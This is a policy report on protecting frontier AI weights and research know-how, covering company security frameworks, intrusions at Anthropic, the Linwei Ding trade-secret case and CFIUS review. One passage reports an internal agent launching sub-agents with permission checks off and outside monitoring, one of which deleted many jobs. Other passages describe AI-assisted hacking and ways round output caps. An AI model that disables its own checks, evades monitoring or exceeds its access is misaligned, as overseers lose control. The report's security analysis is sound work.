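The three leading American developers have each published a policy that ties security to how dangerous a model is. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate recommendations for the whole industry. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these name SL4 and include protecting weights against insiders, including the chief executive. For itself, Anthropic keeps ASL-3 and plans "moonshot" research on security against the best-resourced attackers. It intends to complete significant projects of this kind by the time AI can greatly speed up AI research.

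Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security at about SL2 for models that give serious help with biological weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Of these levels, only SL4 is meant to withstand state hackers, so a model could be quite dangerous before Google DeepMind recommended protecting it from a state.

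OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires measures such as layered defences, restricted access and outside audits for models with "High" capabilities. The framework did not yet specify controls for "Critical" capabilities, and OpenAI committed to halting further development of any such model until it had specified them. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, which made the lack of specified controls a practical problem.

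None of these three policies commits its company to SL5. They are difficult to rank by strictness because the companies define dangerous capabilities differently. Google DeepMind's is the easiest to compare with RAND's framework, but the level it recommends does not show what security the company has built.

### Two intrusions at Anthropic

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The contractors could query the model but did not reach its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes. The company's own monitoring had not caught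 the misuse, and it would be unwise to count on a tip if the intruder were a foreign intelligence service.

The other intrusion was in October. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic said the agents had not reached weights, source code or users' conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed security research standards.

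If Anthropic's account is right, either the separation between its networks held or the agents never tested it. Even so, salary records and private messages from the business systems could help a foreign service choose which engineer to bribe or impersonate, and that engineer's access might then get it into the systems that hold the weights.

### Why levels 4 and 5 cost so much

Much of the burden of protecting weights falls on the company's own researchers. Some of RAND's experts argued that weights cannot be secure unless a developer limits authorised access to a few tens of people. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Researchers adjust models, study their internal workings and fix faults in them, and each restriction slows some of this work. RAND's SL4 also includes source-code audits for all hardware used on devices, a ban on unauthorised devices, and a security team that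 other departments cannot overrule. Finding people with the right experience may be easier than meeting the other requirements. Constantin notes that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and that a former head of the NSA sits on its board.

Serving customers is a bigger obstacle. A developer could keep a research model in an isolated room, but it has to serve a commercial model to millions of people over the internet. In February 2026, customers could reach Anthropic's main models through its own service and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each service needs copies of the weights near the chips that run them, and stealing any one of those copies would be enough.

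A limit on outgoing data gives less protection when a developer runs many copies of a model, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one group of chips running a copy produces 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second, or about 20 kilobytes of text. If the developer capped the group's output at that rate, an intruder would need about 19 months to extract a one-terabyte model through it, even using all of that capacity. An intruder who controlled 100 such groups, and took a different part of the file from each, would need less than six days. The cap therefore works only if the developer can stop an intruder from moving between machines, or notice when many of them behave oddly. RAND's experts disagreed about this defence more than about most others. Some thought it was extremely useful and caused little disruption, while others thought it was ineffective and harmful to ordinary use.

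Higher levels also require different equipment. At SL4, developers can no longer trust general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so they may have to rearrange their data centres. SL5 requires devices that do not yet exist, such as a sealed module that would run a model without revealing its weights. Some of this work could take years, so a developer that waits for proof of a serious attack may start too late.

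A company that took on the burden of this security alone might fall behind its competitors. Anthropic has said that some later safeguards, such as making its models robust against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible without coordination. That example concerns misuse rather than theft, but the commercial pressure is similar.

### AI that can hack

RAND's ratings describe what attackers could do in 2024, before AI became good at hacking. Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a spying campaign disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to do 80 to 90% of the work of attacking about thirty targets. In a later threat report, Anthropic (2026) argued that AI poses a larger danger by helping attackers at every stage, so that they work faster and on more targets with fewer resources, than by developing new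 exploits.

If AI lets a criminal gang do what only a state could do in 2024, the same security level will protect a developer against fewer attackers. RAND noted that even the most advanced states rarely mount top-priority operations, which rely on dedicated teams and immense resources. AI could also make these operations more common by doing part of the teams' work.

The same tools help defenders, who have full access to their own code and can search it for flaws before anyone attacks it. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed a public letter describing a "defenders' window" in which companies could use AI to fix weaknesses that had built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). But finding a flaw helps only once every affected machine has the fix. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a password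 manager whose attackers began by exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix became available.

AI agents working within a company are also a new kind of insider. The August risk report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's monitoring did not cover them. One of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs, probably by mistake, and Anthropic noticed the problem only because of the deletion. A foreign intelligence service that hijacked such an agent would presumably try to avoid doing anything so noticeable.

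Anthropic expects weights to become harder to defend. The company is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and it thinks AI's abilities are improving faster than defences. As it makes distillation and other routes to its models more difficult, theft becomes relatively more attractive. AI will probably help defenders most when the system around the weights is small enough to check completely, as RAND recommends at SL4, and least in a sprawling company with old software and many suppliers.

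### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could write in its framework that it does not defend against state attackers and still comply.

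Developers must report certain "critical safety incidents" to California within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a model and used it for spying, the developer would probably not have to report it. The legislation that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would count the theft itself as an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

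European law goes further. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show compliance. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers they expect. They must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

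A draft of the code set RAND's SL3 as the minimum security level, but the final version does not specify a numbered level. Anthropic signed the code although its ASL-3 standard covers only unsophisticated insiders. It is unclear whether the Commission would consider that adequate.

US federal law imposes no general duty to protect model weights. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys, covering theft and tampering among other risks, and to include them in its procurement rules. The standards must extend existing frameworks such as the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors. RAND places even the highest tier of that certification among the measures for SL3, so contractors would need to do considerably more to keep out a state.

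## Can know-how be protected when it is in people's heads?

A developer can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers carry their knowledge of how to build the next model wherever they go. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the five security levels for weights to this know-how in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They judged that developers can make it considerably harder to steal, but that protecting it from a determined state would change how researchers work and even where they live. Courts can punish some thieves afterwards, but prosecutors often struggle to prove that a thief meant to help a foreign government.

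### Why know-how leaks

RAND researchers group insights by whether they help train a model, improve it after training, or run it better or more cheaply. A single insight often exists in code, documents and people's memories, so securing the code protects only one copy.

Even the most valuable insights can leak easily. RAND gives the example of attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, which is the design behind most large language models. Google published the idea in 2017, but if it had kept the idea secret, a stranger could have overheard it on a phone call or at a party. Capping outgoing data helps protect model weights, but it doesn't stop ideas from leaking through conversation.

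The risk of a leak also depends on how many people know the secret. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows an insight has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 20 people and about 92% with 500. This reasoning explains why RAND made compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that few people know all of them, its central principle.

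Rivals can learn some insights without a leak, by inferring them from a product's behaviour or discovering them independently. Protection therefore mostly delays rivals. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival six months behind needs about 1.7 times as much computing to get the same result. A rich company can pay for the extra computing, but a company short of chips may not be able to get it.

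### RAND's five levels for insights

RAND consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and listed 44 ways to steal insights. It had already listed 38 of them as ways to steal model weights. The six additions include recruiting or questioning former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of a person in a seemingly innocent conversation.

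| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main additions for insights |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection; private AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Formal compartments, labelled documents, staff screening and monitoring |
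| ISL4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Encryption between compartments, shielded rooms, rules on travel and relationships |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated sites, security-cleared staff, no remote work, on-site living quarters |

RAND is as cautious about ISL5 as it was about SL5. Each ISL level adds to the measures for protecting weights at the corresponding SL level, although a company could reasonably protect its know-how more strongly than its weights, or the reverse.

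Compartments become stricter at each level. At ISL2, teams avoid sharing sensitive work with people who don't need it. At ISL3, the company must keep lists of who may know what, and its login systems enforce them. At ISL4, even an administrator in one compartment cannot read another's files, and at ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That last rule is a poor fit for AI research, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

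The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mostly because of the defender's mistakes. The experts worried most about employees who talk too freely, a problem that technical controls cannot fix. Internal AI tools are a newer problem, because a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show an engineer material from a compartment they aren't cleared for.

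RAND also found a gap at ISL4. Compartmentalising information limits what a planted employee can take, but it doesn't help identify that person. Using staff with security clearances at ISL5 is a more direct but still imperfect defence, and a company may need the government's help to arrange the clearances.

The experts agreed that insider threats matter but disagreed about soundproofing and shielded rooms. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money. Only one of the 20 was listed as an expert in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge the threats than to judge how much security measures would hinder research.

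### What the law punishes

US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A technique that someone has memorised can qualify. But an owner who publishes a secret loses the protection, and a rival does not break trade secret law by discovering the technique independently or working it out from studying a product.

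Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let owners of trade secrets sue in federal court. A judge can order a former employee not to use a secret but cannot stop that person taking a new job merely because of what they know. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. A researcher can therefore take years of experience to a rival, and to win a lawsuit the old employer must show that the researcher took, used or disclosed a particular secret, or was about to.

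Theft of trade secrets is one of two kinds of theft that the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes a federal crime. To convict under section 1832, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took a secret without permission, meant it to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine per count, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

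To prove economic espionage under section 1831, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or one of its agents. They need not prove harm to the owner. The maximum penalty rises to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

In *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the Second Circuit appeals court ruled that prosecutors need not show that the foreign government asked for the theft or even knew of it. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, had sought money and partnerships from Chinese government bodies for his own businesses. He received 24 months in prison for conspiracy to commit economic espionage, according to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Zheng*.

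Export law can apply even when nobody has stolen anything. If an American company shows or describes a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export, and the company may need a licence first. The rule covers only technology that the Commerce Department controls, and it does not apply to published information or to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. If a trusted employee who is a US citizen sells secrets to a foreign service, the rule does not apply, at least until the secrets reach a foreigner.

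### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use for AI, run efficiently in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. He copied text from Google's documents into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

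Prosecutors said the former Google engineer moved 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, in about a year (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). The secrets concerned Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He had taken written know-how about the machines that train models, and none of the seven categories in the charges was a model's weights.

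Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers. A Zhisuan document from that November mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

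Google had many of the controls that RAND recommends at ISL3. It monitored data transfers, restricted the files to staff who needed them for their work, and compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. But Ding was allowed to read the files, and on three days in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office when he was in China.

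On 2 December he uploaded more files while still in China, and Google noticed. When Google questioned him six days later, he said he had wanted evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about the earlier uploads. It checked his full history only on 29 December, after learning that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to China for 7 January.

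More than 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google passed its findings to the FBI within days of finding out (The Wire China), and agents searched his home on 6 January 2024. If he had flown a week earlier, prosecutors might never have been able to try him.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

A grand jury charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025, prosecutors replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. His lawyers argued that the espionage counts were invalid because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed and held, as the Second Circuit had, that the law does not require government sponsorship (Courthouse News).

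At trial, the former Google engineer argued that the documents did not meet the definition of a trade secret (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* cites his application to a Shanghai talent programme, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. It also cites evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled bodies.

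The problem was timing, because a defendant must have the intent when committing the theft. The jury had heard that Ding stole the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence about Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. Prosecutors replied that he had planned to work with those bodies all along. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, but Chhabria said they had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft.

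In June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August, he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He wrote that nothing at trial had linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government, and that by late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

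Prosecutors might have done better if they had clearly charged the December download as a separate theft, but this is far from certain because Judge Chhabria also saw no sign that Ding planned to give the secrets to anyone in the government. Ding's incompetence helped him too. Chhabria called his conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), and the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) argue in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. A professional spy would leave less evidence of other kinds, so section 1831 may be hardest to use in the most important cases.

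On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each of the seven counts carried up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can appeal against an acquittal of this kind, but it is unclear whether they have.

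On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment company that had backed it, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2023, which requires no jury and covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)). The restriction will hurt an investment company that wants American money much more than a start-up whose founder is facing prison in California.

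Sanctions may be more realistic than prosecution against companies abroad. In July 2026, the Justice Department dropped an economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group, after 15 years. In *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, the law firm Sidley says that criminal court is often the hardest and most expensive place to get a result, and points to lawsuits and economic measures as alternatives.

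### The OpenAI arrest and the Megaspeed affair

Two other matters became public in October 2026, though neither is a proven case of foreign spying. On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. A court kept the engineer in custody after prosecutors, in a request for detention, cited "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). Risk of flight is a usual concern in such requests, and citing these ties does not amount to alleging that a Saudi agency ordered the recording.

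The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud computing company already under scrutiny over whether it had helped Nvidia's restricted chips reach Chinese users. On 29 October, newspapers reported that US officials suspected one of its executives of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and that she had met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, several times (Revell, 2026, *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). President Trump had reportedly been briefed and chosen to do nothing (Shanklin, 2026, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target*).

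The allegations grew over the following week. Berkowitz (2026), in *Nvidia CEO under growing scrutiny amid reported ties to Chinese spy*, summarises reports that the authorities in Singapore and Taiwan shared the suspicion, and that Chinese intelligence officials had recruited the executive specifically to spy on Huang. She allegedly aimed to persuade him to lobby for chip exports to China. Nvidia denies that she was more than an ordinary business contact and says nobody gave her sensitive information. The Chinese government denies using her to spy on Huang.

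On 5 November, several Republican committee chairmen in the House asked Huang for a briefing and gave him until 11 November to agree a date. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, promised that Congress would investigate. The public evidence then consisted of what officials had told newspapers. The claim that China recruited her was much more specific than the original report of a suspicion.

If the reports are right, the operation was aimed at influence, which trade-secret law is poorly suited to prevent. A person who secretly acts for a foreign government in the United States can break other laws, including one that requires such agents to notify the Attorney General. But an executive who comes to believe that chip exports are good policy and openly argues for them has committed no crime. Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to want those sales, so its lobbying is weak evidence that anyone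 manipulated Huang.

### Vetting and watching staff

Companies have responded partly by hiring people who used to do this work for the government. Anthropic has recruits from the intelligence agencies who monitor its staff, and in 2025 it set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA (Constantin). Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly and monitors insider risk. It has also warned investors that state-backed actors could put pressure on employees after they join.

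The main weakness of vetting at hiring is that it cannot detect what happens later. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first known upload, and the job offer from Rongshu arrived a few weeks after that. No check when he was hired in 2019 could have found either. Vetting works better against applicants with false identities, because the deception already exists when they apply.

Briefings on how a foreign service might use a paid consulting call or a conference invitation make engineers less likely to give something away by accident, but they do little to stop deliberate theft. Ding stole from Google even though the company trained all its staff to protect confidential information and he had signed a code of conduct promising to do so.

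Monitoring can catch deliberate theft, but it will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 researchers work for a foreign intelligence service. A system that flags 90% of spies and 2% of everyone else would flag about 42 people, about 40 of them innocent. The company can manage this if a flag leads to a quiet check of the logs, but dismissing people who are flagged could ruin innocent researchers' careers. RAND's higher security levels add rules on staff's travel, relationships and social media, which many researchers would resent even if they were never falsely accused.

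Former intelligence officers know how spies recruit insiders and may already have the clearances to receive government warnings. But they come from agencies whose employees accept lie-detector tests and limits on foreign contacts as part of the job. Most AI researchers have not accepted such terms, and the best can easily find work elsewhere.

### The China Initiative

Critics of counterintelligence in research object that it casts suspicion on people because of where they come from. They usually cite the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 against economic espionage and trade-secret theft linked to China. By late 2021, MIT Technology Review had identified 77 cases with 148 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, about a quarter had been convicted, and only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage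 Act.

In many of the cases against academics, prosecutors alleged undisclosed links with Chinese institutions but no theft. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first of these academics to stand trial. After a jury failed to agree, the judge acquitted him in September 2021, finding that the rules had confused him and that he had not tried to deceive the government (Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021)).

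The conviction figure is low partly because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, where American prosecutors could not reach them. The small share of espionage charges reflects worse on the initiative, because its stated purpose was to catch economic spies.

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no sign that bias had influenced any decision and that the threat from China was real. But he accepted that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department replaced the initiative with a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and other states.

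The perception did harm. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities, which Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. AI companies have an unusual amount to lose. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. A policy that drove even a tenth of these China-educated researchers to China would legally transfer a great deal of know-how.

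Ding's prosecution, which began two years after the initiative ended, raised the same suspicion. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). He later rejected a claim that they had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury (Law360), and he let the theft convictions stand. The evidence for those convictions came from Ding's conduct. He hid two outside jobs, copied files in a way that avoided the monitoring and had a colleague scan his badge. A company can check every employee for such conduct, whatever their nationality.

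## How does the United States review foreign investment in AI companies?

An investor who attends board meetings can sometimes lawfully learn the kind of information that Linwei Ding secretly copied from Google. The main American safeguard is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews deals and can attach conditions to them or refer them to the president, who can forbid them. CFIUS can review even very small stakes in some AI companies. It has much less power over a foreign company that hires American researchers, licenses American technology or opens its own laboratory in California.

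The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) began in 1975 and at first did little more than monitor foreign investment. In 1988 Congress gave the president power to block acquisitions, and in 2018 it allowed the committee to review some smaller stakes as well. Nine departments and White House offices are full members, including the departments of the Treasury, Defense, Commerce and Justice. The Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat from the investor but has no vote.

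### Deals that give control

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business, whatever the price or industry. A "foreign person" can be an American company that foreigners control, so a foreign buyer cannot avoid review by setting up a subsidiary in Delaware.

The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control*, published in the eCFR, defines control as the power to decide important matters, such as selling the company's main assets, closing a research site or dismissing senior managers, whether or not the investor uses that power. The rights attached to the shares therefore matter more than their number. An investor with 7% of the votes has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders.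 The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Shifts Focus of Critical Technology Mandatory Notifications to Export Controls* notes that CFIUS has long read "control" to mean something closer to "substantial influence".

### Smaller stakes that bring access

Since February 2020, CFIUS has also been able to review some investments that don't give the foreign investor control of a business. These rules apply to American businesses that make or develop critical technologies, run certain critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data. Such companies are called TID businesses, for technology, infrastructure and data.

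The investor must also gain some kind of access or influence. According to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, any one of three rights is enough:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, the right to nominate a director, or the right to observe board meetings without voting
- involvement in decisions about the company's critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive data, other than by voting its shares

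The rules set no minimum stake for a review. An investor with 1% and a board observer seat can face one, while an investor with 9% and no special rights usually cannot. Most investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from these rules, but CFIUS can still review their investments if they gain control of a company.

### Whether an AI developer is a TID business

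The regulations have no category for AI, so a developer has to qualify through its technology, its infrastructure or its data.

The definition of "critical technology" depends almost entirely on other laws. It mostly covers items on the government's lists of controlled arms, nuclear equipment, dangerous biological agents and commercial goods with military uses. A company that designs advanced AI chips clearly qualifies, because the Commerce Department controls their export. A company that trains models, even frontier models, qualifies only if its weights, software or technical know-how are on a control list for one of the reasons the definition specifies. The Commerce Department can therefore widen or narrow CFIUS's reach by changing an export rule, without any change to investment law.

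The infrastructure rules are unlikely to bring a non-controlling foreign investment in an AI data centre under review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The list of covered infrastructure in the 2020 regulations, published on GovInfo, includes large oil pipelines, ports and stock exchanges, but it includes data centres only at landing points for undersea cables. Most AI data centres are elsewhere, although one with its own large power plant might qualify under the entries on electricity. A foreign buyer of a whole data centre business would still need to consider CFIUS, because the deal would give it control.

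The developer of a large consumer chatbot probably qualifies most easily through the personal data it holds. The regulations cover identifiable information about people's physical or mental health if a company has held or collected it on more than one million people in the past year. Many users tell chatbots about their health, so a developer with tens of millions of users would struggle to argue that it fell below that number. The one-million minimum does not apply to a company that tailors its products to a national security agency.

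CFIUS's power to review an investment can depend on why the developer qualifies as a TID business. An observer seat allows review at any TID business, but access to technical information does so only if someone would need that information to make a critical technology or to understand critical infrastructure. If a developer qualified only because of its users' data, and a foreign investor with a 3% stake received private briefings on its training methods but no board rights, CFIUS would apparently have no power to review the investment. In 2024 Biden told the committee to consider access to such methods, but it can do so only in deals it already has the power to review.

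### When the parties must file

Most filings are voluntary. Companies file because a cleared deal receives a "safe harbor", meaning that CFIUS will not reopen it unless, for example, the parties gave false information or broke the conditions of the clearance. If a deal was not cleared, CFIUS can review it years after it closed.

eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* sets out two situations in which the parties must file at least 30 days before closing. In one, a foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor, and the investor is buying at least 25% of the votes in a TID business.

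The other mandatory filing rule covers critical technology. The parties must file if the American company would need a government licence to export its technology to the investor's country, or to the country of anyone who holds 25% or more of the investor. This applies even if the company has never exported anything. The U.S. Department of the Treasury introduced this test in 2020 to replace one based on a list of 27 industries. An investor who fails to file can face a fine of $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

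### From filing to decision

Parties can file either a short form, called a declaration, or a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration. It can then clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review itself, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion. In the last case, the parties may close the deal, but without the safe harbor.

A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If CFIUS needs longer, it can open an investigation of up to another 45 days, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. It may then refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. The whole process can take up to 120 days from the day CFIUS accepts the notice. With CFIUS's permission, the parties can restart the process by withdrawing and refiling the notice, and they often do this when they need more time to negotiate conditions.

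These conditions, known as mitigation, vary widely, and CFIUS lists examples from 2025 in its annual report to Congress. Under lighter conditions, a company might promise to keep supplying the government or to report before it moves its data. Stricter conditions bar the investor from technical information, or require separate computer networks or a government-approved American security officer. Under a proxy agreement, the investor keeps its financial interest but gives its votes to people acceptable to CFIUS. If no conditions would be enough, the investor can abandon the deal or wait for the president's decision.

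### A sovereign fund buys 4 percent

Suppose a foreign government's investment fund agrees to buy 4% of an American frontier AI developer. The fund will have no veto rights, but one of its employees will be allowed to observe board meetings. The developer has 50 million users, many of whom discuss their health with its chatbot.

A 4% stake without veto rights does not give the fund control. However, the developer's health data makes it a TID business, and the observer seat is one of the three rights that allow CFIUS to review a non-controlling investment in such a business. CFIUS can review the deal unless the fund comes from an exempt country. The 2020 regulations give a nearly identical example, in which a foreign company buys 4% of a maker of critical technology and gains an observer seat.

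Small changes to the facts would change the result.

| Change to the deal | Effect |
|---|---|
| The fund gives up the observer seat and gains no other access or influence | CFIUS cannot review it |
| The fund gains a veto over dismissing senior executives | The fund probably has control |
| The developer would need a licence to export its technology to the fund's country | The parties must file |
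| The fund invests through an American-run fund and gains no access or influence | CFIUS cannot review it |
| The fund gains a board seat a year later by buying more shares | CFIUS can review the new purchase |

The fund's government ownership does not make filing compulsory on its own, because 4% is far below the 25% threshold.

If CFIUS reviewed the deal, it would consider the threat from the fund, the weaknesses the deal would expose, and the consequences if the fund exploited them. A board observer might learn that a training method had failed, that the security team was understaffed, or that the Pentagon was about to sign a contract. The fund could pass this information to its home country's intelligence service or to another country's. It would probably not see the model weights, because a board doesn't need them.

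CFIUS could ask that the observer be a government-approved American. It could also require the developer to send the observer a shortened set of board papers and to exclude them from discussions of security, training methods and government work. Other conditions might bar private technical briefings, require advance approval for visits by the fund's staff, and prevent the fund from increasing its stake without permission. An outside auditor could check the papers and visitor logs.

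These conditions would limit much of what the fund could learn at meetings, but they would do less to limit informal influence. A developer that hopes the fund will invest another $5 billion next year has reason to keep it happy, and executives can do that over dinner without breaking any condition. The simplest solution is to drop the observer seat, but that would also put the deal beyond CFIUS's reach and leave the developer just as financially dependent on the fund.

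### What CFIUS did in 2025

CFIUS assessed 347 filings in 2025, made up of 140 declarations and 207 notices. It cleared 92 of the declarations and asked for a full notice for another 36. It investigated 114 of the notices.

The parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS either could not find conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions that the parties refused. The president prohibited two more deals. CFIUS therefore stops more deals through private negotiation than through public orders, and outsiders rarely learn which deals end that way.

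Law firms give different figures for how often CFIUS imposed conditions. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) puts the rate at 12%, while Covington (2026) puts it at about 8%. Both figures are shares of the 207 notices, but the firms appear to count different things.

| What is counted | Notices | Share of 207 notices |
|---|---|---|
| Every kind of condition, including temporary ones and those for abandoned deals | 25 | 12% |
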